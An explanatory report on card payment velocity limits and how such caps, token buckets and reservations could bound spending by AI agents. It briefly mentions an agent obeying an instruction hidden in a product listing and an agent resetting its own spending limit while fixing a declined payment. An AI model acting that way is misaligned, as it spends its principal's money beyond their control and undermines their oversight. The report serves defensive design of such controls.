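# Payment velocity limits as a model for rate limits on AI agents

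## How a card payment is approved and why its pace is capped

A velocity limit is a hard cap on how many payments an account can make, or how much money it can spend, within a set period known as the window. Banks and other card issuers use these caps to limit the damage a thief can do with a stolen card before its owner notices. Employers and parents use them to keep a cardholder to a budget. Payments are counted by key, which is most often a single card but could also be a person, a device or a payee.

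Payment velocity limits may also suit AI agents. Here, an AI agent is an AI system that pays for things or takes other actions under authority from a person or organisation, its principal. A principal who gives an agent a card may worry, much as a bank does about a stolen card, that money can leave faster than anyone can check where it is going. Whether velocity limits would also work for agents depends on how they work for cards, starting with the few seconds in which an issuer approves a payment.

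### From the merchant's request to settlement

An ordinary Visa or Mastercard payment involves five parties, as the Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025) describes for the UK. The cardholder buys from the merchant. The issuer is the bank or firm that provides the card, and the acquirer is the bank or firm that processes card payments for the merchant. The network, Visa or Mastercard, sits between the issuer and the acquirer and writes the rules. It typically has no contract with either the cardholder or the merchant.

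Suppose someone buys an $80 pair of shoes online. The merchant sends the card details and the amount to its acquirer, and the request travels through the network to the issuer. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), written after a meeting between Mastercard officials and Federal Reserve analysts, describes automated tests that check whether the card is valid, whether the account is open and in good standing, and whether it has enough money or credit for the purchase. Fraud controls run at several points along the route. The issuer's answer then goes back to the merchant, and a yes is called an authorisation. In 2012, Mastercard's average network response time was 130 milliseconds.

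Velocity limits apply at this step. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* describes the process at Stripe, a large payments company that runs cards for other businesses. Stripe first checks the balance, the card's status and any spending controls the business has set. If the payment passes, Stripe can ask the business's own server to approve or decline it. If the server doesn't respond within two seconds, a default setting decides. If Stripe itself times out, the card network may decide using instructions set up in advance, and the network's approval stands even if Stripe had declined the payment. A payment can therefore exceed a hard cap if the system enforcing the cap responds too late.

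Authorisation places a hold on $80 of the buyer's funds but moves no money. The merchant stores a record of the sale and sends it to the acquirer in a batch, usually at least once a day. The network then clears the sales, mainly by sorting the records by issuer, and works out the net sum each bank owes or will receive. The banks pay these sums in settlement. After that, the issuer drops the hold and posts the $80 to the buyer's account. Purchases with a PIN in the United States skip the batch, because a single message carries both the authorisation and the clearing details.

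Before the issuer approves the payment, the buyer can abandon the purchase or deactivate the card, the merchant can refuse the order, and the issuer can decline. After approval, only the merchant can stop the payment. According to Stripe's *Issuing*, a help page on reversals, Stripe cannot cancel a pending authorisation. The cardholder has to ask the merchant to reverse it or wait for it to expire, which usually takes seven days and can take 31 for hotels, airlines and car rental. Deactivating the card on Monday night would not stop the payment for the shoes. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* explains that spending controls and card status do not apply when the merchant collects the money, and that collection on an approved authorisation always succeeds.

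This is because of the card networks' rules. Herbst-Murphy reported that Mastercard's rules require the issuer to honour a sale if the merchant and acquirer submit it on time, and to honour even a late submission if the account is still open and in good standing. The issuer can still claim the money back for the cardholder through a chargeback, but only on certain grounds, such as goods that never arrived, and within a time limit.

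Merchants can also collect some money that the issuer never authorised. A restaurant can collect more than the issuer approved when the diner adds a tip, and a merchant can occasionally collect with no prior authorisation, which Increase's *Card Payment lifecycle* calls a "force push". Issuers can dispute such charges under certain rules, but a cap applied at authorisation cannot prevent them. Cross River's *Velocity controls*, a US bank's guide to its own card caps, confirms that those caps do not apply to clearing messages.

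Apart from these exceptions, the issuer can refuse a payment only during authorisation. Authorisation takes a few seconds at most and involves no employee of the issuer, so any limit on spending has to be a rule written beforehand.

### Card testing and the case for a cap

Thieves often hold card numbers in bulk without knowing which ones still work, and they find out by card testing. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* describes scripts that try large numbers of cards at once, either by making small payments, which owners are less likely to notice, or by saving the cards to a merchant's site. Testers prefer saving cards because the validation this triggers does not usually appear on the owner's statement. In a related attack called enumeration, software guesses card numbers, expiry dates and security codes until a combination passes. At the peak of a wave of card testing in 2022,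 Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day.

Once a card passes, the thief can spend on it or sell it. Visa (2025) put the fraud rate on enumerated accounts at 22 times the normal rate. Of the accounts that suffered fraud, a third were first hit within five days of the approved test. These figures come from a brochure for a Visa detection product and have no published method, so their exact size is uncertain. Some thieves wait much longer. Visa analysed data from two criminal card shops for *Five Forces Reshaping Payment Security in 2025* (2025) and linked 85 to 93% of the exposed accounts to enumeration attacks at least twelve months old. According to Visa, thieves stockpile cards slowly to avoid detection, then spend at "maximum velocity" to outrun fraud controls.

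Once a small test purchase is approved, a thief can move on to large ones and keep buying until somebody notices. Suppose a thief makes a $90 purchase every ten minutes while the card's owner sleeps for eight hours. With no cap and enough credit on the card, the thief makes 48 purchases worth $4,320. With a cap of $500 a day, the issuer approves five purchases, worth $450, and declines the sixth without the owner having to wake up or anyone having to recognize the fraud.

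That last point is the main appeal of a cap. Most fraud detection tries to recognise the thief, often by comparing a payment with the account's history, and this fails when the account has little history. Visa's *Fraud and Compliance Management* says that many accounts in prepaid-style products and other newer card programmes never build up enough history, and it lists velocity rules among the tools that can supplement or replace the usual methods.

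Recognition also fails in scams, because the criminal persuades the genuine cardholder to pay with their own card, and any identity check passes. Visa (2026) reported that scams had become the largest category of consumer payment fraud, with nearly $1 billion of scam activity identified in the second half of 2025. A cap still limits how much the victim can lose on that card in a day.

A cap limits honest spending as firmly as fraud. Someone who buys a fridge and a flight on the same afternoon can hit a $500 cap. The issuer that sets the cap also does not bear all the losses it prevents. Hayashi (2026), in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates*, traced who absorbed fraud losses on US debit cards between 2021 and 2023. For online and other remote purchases on networks such as Visa and Mastercard, merchants' losses rose by 1.1 basis points (hundredths of a percent of the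 value spent) and cardholders' by 0.3, while issuers' fell by 0.1. An issuer may reasonably worry more about angering a customer at the checkout than about fraud.

### Velocity limits, velocity checks and API rate limits

The payments industry uses the term "velocity rules" loosely. Visa applies it to a whole collection of rules, limits and thresholds, while the payments company Adyen applies it to rules that don't necessarily stop a payment. Software developers usually use "rate limit" to mean something that has little to do with money. It helps to distinguish three mechanisms.

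A velocity limit is the hard cap already described. In one of Cross River's examples, a card can make five in-store purchases a day up to a total of $500, and the system declines everything once the card reaches either limit. The bank says the main purpose of its caps is budgeting and lists fraud protection second.

A velocity check takes a similar measurement and uses it to help judge how risky a payment is. Under Adyen's *Standard risk rules*, a merchant can set a threshold for how often one email address or internet address appears in a given period. Crossing the threshold adds to the payment's risk score, as do other clues such as a mismatched billing address, but the payment may still go through. The two mechanisms also differ in what they count. Adyen's velocity rules count attempts, including ones the shopper abandons partway, which would help spot someone trying card after card. Cross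 River's counters go up only when a payment is approved, which suits a cap on spending.

An API is the interface through which one computer system sends requests to another, and an API rate limit restricts how often it can do so. Stripe's *Rate limits* measures these limits in requests per second per account, and software that exceeds them receives an error message. Stripe says the limits are meant to maintain stability and prevent abuse. Checkout.com's *API rate limits* (2025) sets a default of 100 write requests per second, and the company says customers generally reach its limits only when the system is under exceptional load.

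Rate limits can also help prevent fraud. Stripe recommends them against card testing, for instance a cap on how many new customers one internet address can create in a day. But these limits still count requests, so a request to pay $5 counts the same as a request to pay $50,000. Limiting an agent to one request per second protects the server but does almost nothing to protect the principal's bank balance, because the agent can still make 3,600 payments an hour, each of any size.

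### When the spender is an AI agent

Visa's *Agentic Commerce* (2025) describes shopping agents that buy and sell on a person's behalf, and defines agentic AI as autonomous systems that carry out complex tasks without human oversight. The lack of oversight is useful because few people would want an agent that asked before every purchase, but it also means that the person usually learns of a payment after the card issuer has approved it.

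By then the agent may have made many more payments, because it works faster than the principal. If each payment takes two seconds and the agent makes them one after another, it can complete 150 in the five minutes that a principal might need to see a notification, open it and decide that something is wrong. An agent that pays several merchants in parallel can complete more. As with the shoes on Monday night, the principal can deactivate the card to prevent the next payment, but reversing the earlier ones is up to the merchants. A cap lets the principal set a limit once, in advance, that applies however fast the agent works. The agent's mandate is the record of what the principal has authorised, including any such cap.

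Criminals can steal an agent's credentials, but an agent can also do harm with credentials that its principal gave it. It might read a quantity of ten as ten boxes of ten, repeat an order because the confirmation page failed to load, or follow an instruction that a dishonest seller hid in a product listing. These payments resemble scam payments more than stolen-card payments because the credential is valid and the principal authorized the agent to use it, so a system that looks for impostors would not detect them.

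Honest payment software can already be mistaken for fraud. Stripe warns that when a business automatically retries failed payments in sharp bursts and few succeed, the pattern can look like a thief's card testing, and issuers may then become stricter with that business.

That is a worse problem for velocity checks than for velocity limits. Visa already lists velocity checks among the controls designed for fraud at human speed, and it reports that testers now evade them by spreading slow attempts across many merchants. Agents also weaken the checks, because a rapid run of payments is weaker evidence of theft once honest customers also pay by machine. A velocity limit adds up what the agent has spent and stops payments at a set total, whether the cause is a thief or a misread quantity, so it doesn't need to infer anything from speed. The total is hard to choose, however, because an agent that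 books travel for forty employees may have a good reason to spend a month's budget in a minute.

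## How a velocity limit counts payments

Before an issuer can enforce a cap of $500 a day, someone has to decide whether two cards in the same wallet share the $500, when the day begins, and whether a purchase still counts after the shop refunds it. Firms make these choices differently but all call the result a $500 daily limit, so a principal who puts one on an agent's card needs to know how the software calculates the total.

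### The parts of a rule

Checkout.com's *Create risk rules and lists* gives the example `velocity(card_number, 30d, declined) > 1`, which is true when a card number has had more than one declined payment in 30 days. The card number is the key, 30 days is the window, declined payments are what the rule counts, and one is the ceiling. The rule lacks only a scope, which would restrict it to some kinds of payment, such as cash withdrawals or purchases at petrol stations. It is a velocity check for merchants, but a velocity limit has the same parts.

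Stripe and Marqeta, another company that runs cards for other businesses, publish full specifications. The fields below come from Marqeta's *Velocity Controls* and Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*.

| Part | Marqeta | Stripe |
|---|---|---|
| Key | `association`: one cardholder, or everyone with a given card product, each with a separate total | the card or cardholder that carries the limit |
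| Window | `velocity_window`: day, week, month, lifetime or single payment | `interval`: for example a single payment, day, week or month |
| Ceiling | `amount_limit`, plus an optional `usage_limit` on the number of payments | `amount` |
| Scope | `merchant_scope` for a merchant or category, and switches for purchases, cash withdrawals and other payment types | `categories` |
| What counts | `approvals_only` | no setting |

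Marqeta's sample rule limits a cardholder to ten payments and $500.25 a day. Marqeta's controls cannot apply to an individual card, so someone with five cards of the same type gets one allowance for all of them. Adyen's *Use transaction rules* describes a system that keeps a separate total for each card by default, so someone with five cards, each with a $500 limit, could spend $2,500. If an employee at a Marqeta client gets a second card in their own name for an agent, the agent's purchases may use up the employee's allowance.

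The scope of a limit can also mislead. One of Stripe's examples limits a cardholder to $40 a week at fast-food restaurants. This doesn't restrict spending elsewhere, and Stripe advises businesses to combine such limits with lists of allowed or blocked categories. Stripe gives a new card a default limit of $500 a day only if the business sets no spending limit on it, so adding the $40 fast-food limit appears to remove the daily limit and leave only Stripe's default cap of $10,000 on each payment.

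Marqeta's `approvals_only` setting is on by default, so a control applies only to approved payments. According to the field's description, switching it off makes the control apply only to declined ones. A count of declined payments might catch card testing but would be useless as a budget, because a hundred successful purchases would leave it at zero. However, Marqeta's guide to spend controls says that declined authorisations do not count towards a velocity control at all, though it may be describing only the default. Anyone relying on the setting would do well to try it in Marqeta's test environment first. The guide also exempts account verification requests, which card testers prefer.

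Companies differ more openly on how to treat refunds. Marqeta adds refunded money back to the amount a cardholder can spend, but still counts the refunded payment toward the limit on the number of payments. Suppose a cardholder has a limit of $100 and three payments a day, spends $100 in one payment and gets $50 back. The cardholder can then spend another $50, in at most two payments. A larger refund from the day before could not raise the allowance above $100.

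Lithic, another card-issuing company, says in *Spend Limits* that refunds don't reduce the total counted toward any limit except a lifetime one. In its example, a cardholder with a monthly limit of $1,000 spends $900 on day 1 and gets a full refund on day 5, but Lithic still declines a $900 purchase on day 10. Highnote ignores both refunds and reversals, while Cross River subtracts reversals from the total.

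Lithic says its limits are meant to control the rate of spending rather than track a balance. An agent that keeps booking refundable hotels and cancelling them when it finds better ones could soon use up a Lithic limit while spending little overall. Under Marqeta's rule, the same agent could book and cancel all month, provided each refund arrives before the next booking. If a fault made it book and cancel in a loop, only the limit on the number of payments would stop it.

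### Counting payments as well as money

Stripe's limits have no field for the number of payments, so a card with the default limit of $500 a day could make 500 payments of $1. A cap of five payments a day, with no dollar limit, would block the sixth payment but allow five payments of $10,000. Cross River says it offers a count cap to block rapid fraud even when each payment is small, and it combines this with a dollar cap on its card limited to five purchases and $500 a day.

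Mastercard's *Usage Limits* adds a third limit, on the size of each payment. With limits of $500 per day and $150 per payment, a thief needs at least four payments to take the full $500, which gives the cardholder four chances to see an alert.

A limit of zero can block every payment or have no effect, depending on the rules. If a business sets all three of Mastercard's ceilings to zero, Mastercard declines every payment. If even one is above zero, Mastercard ignores the zeros. A business that sets the total to zero and the number of payments to five, perhaps meaning to block all spending, therefore allows five payments of any size. In Lithic's older card limits, zero means no limit, but in its newer *Velocity Limit Rules*, zero blocks every payment the rule covers.

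Network engineers use one allowance to limit both the amount of data and the number of packets. Wroclawski (1997), in *RFC 2211*, set out a standard for reserving capacity on internet links that gives each sender an allowance in bytes and counts any packet below a minimum size as that minimum. Shenker and Wroclawski (1997), in *RFC 2215*, note that this also makes it possible to calculate the maximum packet rate. A payment system could do the same by counting every payment as at least $5, so that a $500 budget would cover at most 100 payments. None of the card specifications above has a field for such a minimum, but a business that approves Stripe payments from its own server could apply one there, or count the payments directly.

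A count limit is harder to set for a machine than for a person. Marqeta's `usage_limit` goes no higher than 100, and the shortest period it can cover is a day. A hundred purchases is plenty for almost any human shopper, but an agent that pays two cents for each of several thousand database lookups would exceed that limit within minutes. The only other setting is −1, which removes the limit on the count.

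### When several limits overlap

Most cards have more than one limit. Suppose an agent's card has a limit of $500 a day and $3,000 a month, and the agent has spent $50 today and $2,900 this month. The daily limit leaves $450 and the monthly limit leaves $100, so the largest payment the issuer will approve is $100, even though the monthly limit has the higher ceiling. In general, if each limit *i* has a ceiling Cᵢ and a running total Sᵢ, the largest possible payment is the smallest value of Cᵢ − Sᵢ.

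Each limit can refuse a payment but none can force an approval, so adding a limit can only reduce what gets through. Marqeta, Stripe and Cross River all work this way. Several parties can therefore set limits without trusting one another, because nobody can loosen a limit set by someone above them. For example, a bank can cap a whole card programme, an employer can set a lower limit for its staff, and an employee can set a still lower one for an agent.

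A business can't always tell from a declined payment which limit stopped it. Marqeta asks businesses to give each control a descriptive name, because it sends that name to the business when the control declines a payment. A detailed name could help an agent's operator tell whether the agent has used up a daily limit, which resets the next day, or a lifetime limit.

Mastercard's system for commercial cards is an exception. According to Mastercard's *Card Controls*, if a business puts two monthly limits in the same set of controls, the higher one applies. A manager who tries to restrain an agent by adding a $200 monthly limit beside the existing $1,000 one therefore changes nothing, and has to edit the original limit instead. Adyen also lets a business write a rule that overrides another in particular circumstances, so a principal should check how a provider combines limits before relying on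 the strictest one to apply.

### The midnight reset

Marqeta and Stripe start each day at midnight UTC, which is 7 p.m. in New York in winter. Suppose a card has a limit of $500 a day and hasn't been used that day. An agent spends $500 at 23:59 UTC. The total returns to zero at midnight, and the agent spends another $500 at 00:01. It has spent $1,000 in two minutes without exceeding the limit on either day.

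A thief could do this on purpose, since the reset times are public. An agent could do it by accident if a batch of purchases started at 6:55 p.m. in New York. Lithic's fixed windows start at midnight Eastern time, and Adyen gives an example that resets at midnight in Amsterdam. A different reset time changes when someone can spend double, but not how much they can spend. Longer windows can put more money at risk, because a cap of $3,000 a calendar month allows $6,000 around midnight at the end of the month.

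A stretch of time of length *t* can overlap at most ⌈t/W⌉ + 1 windows of length W, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Spending in each window is capped at C, so the most anyone can spend in that time is C × (⌈t/W⌉ + 1). Two minutes can overlap two days, so the most anyone can spend in two minutes is $1,000, twice the daily ceiling.

### Rolling windows, lifetime caps and token buckets

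With a rolling window, the issuer adds up the payments from a set period just before each new payment, and the total never resets on a schedule. In an example from Adyen's *Create and manage rules*, a cardholder may spend €200 in six hours, so when the cardholder tries to pay at 7 p.m., Adyen checks the spending since 1 p.m. This report uses "rolling" as Lithic and Cross River do, for a window that moves with each payment. Elsewhere, Adyen calls this a "sliding" interval and uses "rolling" for a window that resets on a schedule.

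Under a limit of $500 in any 24 hours, the agent's second purchase, at 00:01, fails because the payment from 23:59 still counts. That payment stays in the total until 23:59 the next night. Over a longer time *t*, a cap of C per window W allows at most C × ⌈t/W⌉, because *t* divides into ⌈t/W⌉ periods no longer than W, each allowing at most C.

A rolling window can be shorter than its name suggests. Lithic's older "monthly" limit covers only about the last 25 days, so a cardholder with a $1,000 limit could spend the full amount on the 1st of the month and again on the 27th. Lithic's newer rules let the window be set anywhere from ten seconds to 31 days.

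A lifetime cap allows C in total, however long the card stays open. Marqeta uses one to make a single-use card, which allows one payment of up to $1,000. A lifetime cap may not count every payment in the card's past, though. Marqeta's counts only payments made after the control is created, whereas its daily, weekly and monthly controls also count payments from earlier in the current period.

The token bucket comes from internet traffic control, and the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* explains it in detail. Applied to money, it works like an allowance that refills continuously. The allowance starts at its maximum of *b* dollars and, whenever it is below that maximum, refills at *r* dollars an hour. A payment goes through only if the allowance covers it, and the system then deducts the payment.

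The bound on spending is easy to derive. Whenever a stretch of *t* hours begins, the allowance holds at most *b*. During those hours at most *rt* flows in. Nobody can spend more than was there at the start plus what arrived, so:

spending in time *t* ≤ *b* + *rt*

This is true whenever the stretch begins, so there is no special moment like midnight. Wroclawski's standard requires traffic to obey the same bound over all time periods.

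Suppose a bucket holds $500 and refills at $500 a day, or about 35 cents a minute. If the agent empties it at 23:59, it holds about 69 cents at 00:01, so the second purchase fails. But the agent can still spend up to $1,000 in 24 hours by spending the full bucket at once and then spending each dollar as it arrives. To guarantee no more than $500 in any 24 hours, the bucket's capacity *b* and a day's refill must add up to $500, for example $250 each. With that split, a $300 payment can never go through, because the bucket never holds more than $250.

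The table compares the worst cases, including a weekend from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. It assumes that every payment enters the running total immediately. In practice, a delay called counter lag can let more payments through.

| Limit | Most in time *t* | Two minutes | 24 hours | Weekend (63 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 a day, reset at midnight | C × (⌈t/W⌉ + 1) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
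| $500 in any 24 hours | C × ⌈t/W⌉ | $500 | $500 | $1,500 |
| Bucket of $500, refilled at $500 a day | b + rt | $500.69 | $1,000 | $1,812.50 |
| Bucket of $250, refilled at $250 a day | b + rt | $250.35 | $500 | $906.25 |
| $500 for the card's lifetime | C | $500 | $500 | $500 |

The fixed window and the larger bucket both allow $1,000 in 24 hours, but a thief can spend it in two minutes under the fixed window and needs a full day under the bucket. If someone is watching the account, the bucket gives them most of a day to deactivate the card.

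### Windows for an agent that works in bursts

A limit that renews every day works partly because most people check their accounts now and then and spend little overnight. An agent can spend each new allowance as soon as it arrives, at any hour. If it develops a fault on Friday evening, every renewing limit in the table lets it keep spending until someone returns on Monday. Mastercard's commercial controls partly solve this by letting a business restrict a card to set hours and days, such as when someone is at work, but this gives up one of the main advantages of an agent, which is that it can work unattended.

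A lifetime cap suits an agent with a defined job. A principal who wants a flight for under $800 can issue a card with an $800 lifetime cap, and the agent can never spend more than that on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar budget, set for each task and each user, for the cost of running the AI model itself. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets for that cost. If an agent runs indefinitely, the principal would have to top up the cap from time to time, and each top-up is a natural time to review what the agent has bought.

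A lifetime cap holds only if the agent cannot reset it. At Cross River, deleting and recreating the control restarts the total from zero. At Highnote, detaching the control from a card and reattaching it does the same. An agent should therefore not have the credentials that manage its own limits, because it could reset the total while trying to fix a declined payment.

A token bucket suits continuing work with irregular timing better than a daily window does. An agent that restocks an office may buy nothing for three days and then place a dozen orders in a minute. The principal can set *b* to the cost of the largest ordinary batch and *r* to the average pace of spending. A rolling window also allows the batch, but it may then block all spending for a full day before restoring the whole allowance at once. Six hours after a $500 batch, a bucket that refills at $500 a day already holds $125,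 so the agent can buy a box of printer paper it forgot to order.

One limit rarely controls both the speed and the total of spending well, so engineers combine limits. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes pairing a small bucket that refills quickly with a large one that refills slowly. Rolling windows can be combined in the same way. With a cap of $200 in any hour and $500 in any 24 hours, an agent needs at least two hours to spend $500: $200 at the start, $200 an hour later and $100 an hour after that. Adding a lifetime cap of $3,000 would limit the spending from a fault that lasted for weeks.

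Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes how the AI developer already combines limits on the use of its models. A token bucket restricts how fast a customer can send requests and text, and a separate cap restricts spending in each calendar month. The cap is $500 on the Start tier and resets at midnight UTC on the first of the month, so it has the same weakness as the daily cap above. Anthropic also limits how sharply usage can grow, so a customer can exceed its recent peak by only a fixed step each minute. A similar rule for payments might stop a runaway agent early, but it would also block the office agent after its three quiet days. Anthropic tells customers to start bulk jobs slowly, which an agent can do with a thousand small lookups but not with a single large invoice.

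None of these settings handles very large bursts safely. If an agent has to book $24,000 of travel for forty employees in one minute, a bucket large enough for the bookings also allows a $24,000 mistake once it has refilled. A cap of $24,000 per calendar month would allow $48,000 of spending around the end of the month. It is safer to keep the everyday limit low and make an exception for the known job. The principal can put the trip on a separate card with a lifetime cap, or briefly raise the usual limit. Mastercard's processing system supports such temporary changes and reverses them automatically. In its example, a client's €300 limit at cash machines rises to €600 for a month and to €900 for one day within that month, then returns to €600 and finally to €300.

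## How much can be lost before a limit stops the spending

A cap of $500 a day limits losses to $500 a day only if the issuer's running total is up to date at every payment and merchants collect exactly what the issuer approved. But the total can be 30 seconds old, and a restaurant can collect 20% more than the approved amount. The loss also depends on how long the spending continues before someone stops it.

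### How quickly someone stops the spending

Let *T* be the time between the first bad payment and the moment someone blocks the card. Without a cap, the loss is the pace of spending multiplied by *T*, so an agent that spends $100 a second for 20 minutes spends $120,000. With a cap of C per window, and a total that is always up to date:

loss ≤ *n* × C

Here *n* is the number of allowances the agent can use in time *T*. For a lifetime cap, *n* is 1. For a cap on spending in any 24 hours, *n* is *T* in days, rounded up. If the cap resets at midnight instead, *n* is one higher.

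A cap makes a fast reaction less important. The agent uses up a rolling daily allowance of $500 in five seconds, so blocking the card after 20 minutes saves no more than blocking it after 20 hours. Blocking it on the first day rather than the third saves $1,000. Hardly anyone can react to an alert in five seconds, but most people can react within a day, which keeps the loss to $500.

This assumes that the rules work and that a block takes effect when someone orders it. Tesco Bank, a UK retail bank, had trouble with both in November 2016, when attackers took £2.26 million in 48 hours. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, later fined the bank £16.4 million for a "largely avoidable" incident. It found that the bank had not configured certain authentication and fraud detection rules with due care, and had not responded to the attack with enough rigour, skill or urgency.

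Tesco Bank's fraud system reacted fairly quickly, at 4 a.m. on a Saturday, two hours after the attack began, according to ITPro's *Tesco Bank fined £16.4m for failings in ‘largely avoidable’ cyber attack*. It automatically texted customers to ask them to call, and their calls soon overwhelmed the helpline. *U.K. Cyber-Security Fine* (Srivastava, Pearce and Kaplan, 2018) describes the failures that followed. The fraud strategy team took 21 hours to start on the problem. Nobody could reach the manager responsible for incidents, because the weekend rota gave a wrong phone number. The team's first blocking rule did not work, and nobody checked it. Most of the suspicious payments came from Brazil, so the team wrote another rule, but entered a currency code instead of Brazil's country code and took nearly four hours to notice. Outside experts then found that the authorisation system could not block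 the remaining payments, because the bank had configured it by customer account rather than by card.

The theft averaged about £47,000 an hour. At that rate, the first 21 hours would have cost about £990,000 and the wrong code almost £190,000, though the actual rate must have varied. The bank's controls stopped 80% of the unauthorised transactions, but the rest got through over two days.

The regulator's complaint was about fraud rules, not velocity limits, but a wrong code or key can disable a cap just as easily. A cap the bank had set and tested beforehand would not have depended on a phone number. But it would have had to be low, because the attackers took an average of only £274 from each of the 8,261 accounts. An AI agent's principal can run a similar test by setting a $1 limit on a spare card and checking that a $2 payment fails.

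### Counter lag

Even a correctly configured cap can let too much spending through if the running total is out of date. Stripe adds up card spending on a "best-effort" basis and warns that a payment may take up to 30 seconds to appear in the total (the counter lag).

Suppose an agent has a $500 cap and makes twenty $5 payments a second. After five seconds it has spent $500, but the total may still be zero, because the first payment can take 30 seconds to appear. The total then reaches $500 only after 35 seconds, by which time the agent has made 700 payments worth $3,500. A person who pays $5 every ten seconds makes three more payments during the lag and overshoots by about $15. In general:

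overshoot = payments per second × average amount × lag

| Spender | Time to spend $500 | Overshoot in 30 seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person paying $5 every ten seconds | about 17 minutes | $15 | $515 |
| Agent paying $5 every two seconds | over 3 minutes | $75 | $575 |
| Agent making twenty $5 payments a second | 5 seconds | $3,000 | $3,500 |

The overshoot can happen again in every window. If *p* is the number of payments per second, *a* the average amount and *d* the lag in seconds, the bound becomes:

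loss ≤ *n* × (C + *p* × *a* × *d*)

If the fast agent starts 35 seconds before a midnight reset, it can spend $3,500 on each side of midnight, or $7,000 in 70 seconds.

These figures assume a steady pace, the full 30-second lag on every payment, and an issuer that approves everything until the total reaches the cap. Stripe gives 30 seconds as the upper end, so the usual overshoot is probably smaller.

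Other things would slow the agent too. If each checkout takes two seconds, the agent would have to run forty at once to make twenty payments a second. The merchant or the issuer might limit its requests or mistake the burst for card testing. Payments at this pace are most plausible for services that sell to software, such as databases that charge for each lookup, but lookups are cheap. At two cents each, twenty a second would overshoot the limit by only $12.

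The agent can also run out of money. Each approved payment immediately reduces the business's Stripe balance, so an agent drawing on a $1,000 balance would stop at about $1,000 instead of $3,500. The exception is a payment that the card network approves after Stripe times out, because Stripe holds no funds for it.

Large payments can cause the same loss at a much lower rate. While the running total still shows zero, the issuer will approve any payment up to $500. If an agent books three hotel rooms at once for $450 each, all three payments can go through, for a total of $1,350. At the extreme, twenty $500 payments a second for 30 seconds come to $300,000. A separate limit on the size of each payment keeps *a* down, and counter lag doesn't weaken this limit because the issuer can check each payment against it without a running total.

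Alerts help little at this speed. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* suggests that businesses notify the cardholder when spending crosses a threshold such as 80% of the limit. The fast agent spends the last 20% of a $500 limit in one second.

Firms other than Stripe also have a lag. Highnote's *Configure Velocity Controls* gives a delay of up to 15 seconds, which would halve the overshoots in the table. Lithic describes its totals as "eventually consistent", meaning they catch up after a delay, and warns that spending may exceed the limit.

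The delays are longer for spending on AI models. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly spending caps for developers who use Google's Gemini models. The caps lag by about ten minutes, and customers pay for any overshoot. A cap with that delay is still far better than none. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* reports that someone used a stolen key to run up $82,314 on 11 and 12 February 2026 on the account of a three-person company that normally spent about $180 a month. The misuse lasted at most 48 hours, so it averaged at least $286 every ten minutes. At $286 every ten minutes, a $500 cap with a ten-minute lag would have stopped the spending at roughly $800.

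Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* advises customers to set a cap slightly below the most they are willing to spend. This works when the overshoot is small. The person in the table could set a cap of $485 and stay within $500. The fast agent overshoots by $3,000, so no cap is low enough to keep it within $500. Its principal also has to limit how fast it spends. To keep the total within $600 with a $500 cap and a 30-second lag, the agent can spend at most $3.33 a second, or forty $5 payments a minute. An API rate limit could enforce that pace if another rule limited each payment to $5.

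### Charges that grow after approval

The card schemes restrict how much merchants can add in tips and fees after the issuer approves a payment. *Handle Overcaptures*, a guide from the business card issuer Airwallex, lists the allowances. Taxis, restaurants, bars and hairdressers can collect up to 20% more than the issuer approved, and hotels and cruise lines up to 15% more. Car rental firms can add 15% or $75, whichever is greater, so a $100 rental can become $175. The allowance is 15% for most other remote purchases, which probably include most of what an agent buys.

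Airwallex has to honour these charges even if they exceed the card's spending limit or take the customer's balance below zero. But if a hotel requests a further authorisation for room service, the business can decline it.

If *f* is the largest share that merchants can add, the bound becomes:

loss ≤ *n* × (C + *p* × *a* × *d*) × (1 + *f*)

With no lag, $500 of approved online purchases can cost $575. For the fast agent, the total rises from $3,500 to $4,025. The formula leaves out the $75 allowance on small car rentals and any charge a merchant submits without authorisation.

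It also ignores money that the principal gets back later. In one of Stripe's examples, a merchant is approved for $75 but collects $92, which is 23% more. Software can compare the two amounts and dispute the extra $17. The business has 110 days after the payment clears to submit the dispute. A dispute may reduce the final loss, but it doesn't stop the original charge.

### Reserving money before each payment

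Counter lag lets an agent exceed its limit because the issuer checks the spending total at one moment and updates it later. Suppose an agent has spent $450 of its $500 limit and makes two $40 payments at once. Each payment alone would bring the total to $490, so both pass, and the agent ends up spending $530.

The software can prevent this by checking the limit and reserving the money in one indivisible step. It locks the total, confirms that the payment fits, adds the amount and unlocks the total, and only then lets the payment proceed. The first $40 payment raises the total to $490. The second would raise it to $530, so the software refuses it. Other payments have to wait while the software updates the total, but not for the first purchase to finish.

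*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents and traces it to the escrow method that O'Neil proposed for databases in 1986. If the reservations total no more than a limit C, and no final charge exceeds its reservation, then the charges can't total more than C. This holds however fast the agent spends, because every payment is counted before the money leaves. The reservation has to include any extra the merchant can collect, so if a restaurant can add 20% to a $100 bill, the reservation must be $120.

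The software also has to decide when to release a reservation. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents. The system releases a reservation if it is certain the action never started. If the outcome is unclear and it has no better measurement, it counts the full amount as spent. The same rule would suit payments. If an agent loses its connection just after submitting an $80 order, the merchant may or may not have received it. Releasing the $80 would let the agent order again and perhaps pay twice from an allowance that covers only one order.

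*Token Budgets* tested reservations with three agents that shared a budget for calls to an AI model. The budget was 60 units and each call cost 23, so it covered two calls. Without a lock, all three agents checked the budget before any of them recorded its spending, and they spent 69 units in every one of 30 trials. With a lock and a reservation, they never exceeded the budget in 30 trials. The trials were almost identical, so they demonstrate the mechanism but can't show how often it fails in real use. Eleven of the 110 entries in the paper's catalogue, which also includes feature requests and known design gaps, fall into the same category.

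A principal can add reservations to a Stripe card by approving payments from its own server. Stripe suggests running a velocity check there, and the server could also keep an up-to-date total and reserve money for each payment before approving it. If the server misses Stripe's two-second deadline, the default should be to decline the payment. Otherwise, a burst of payments that overloads the server would also disable the limit.

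### The cost in delay and idle money

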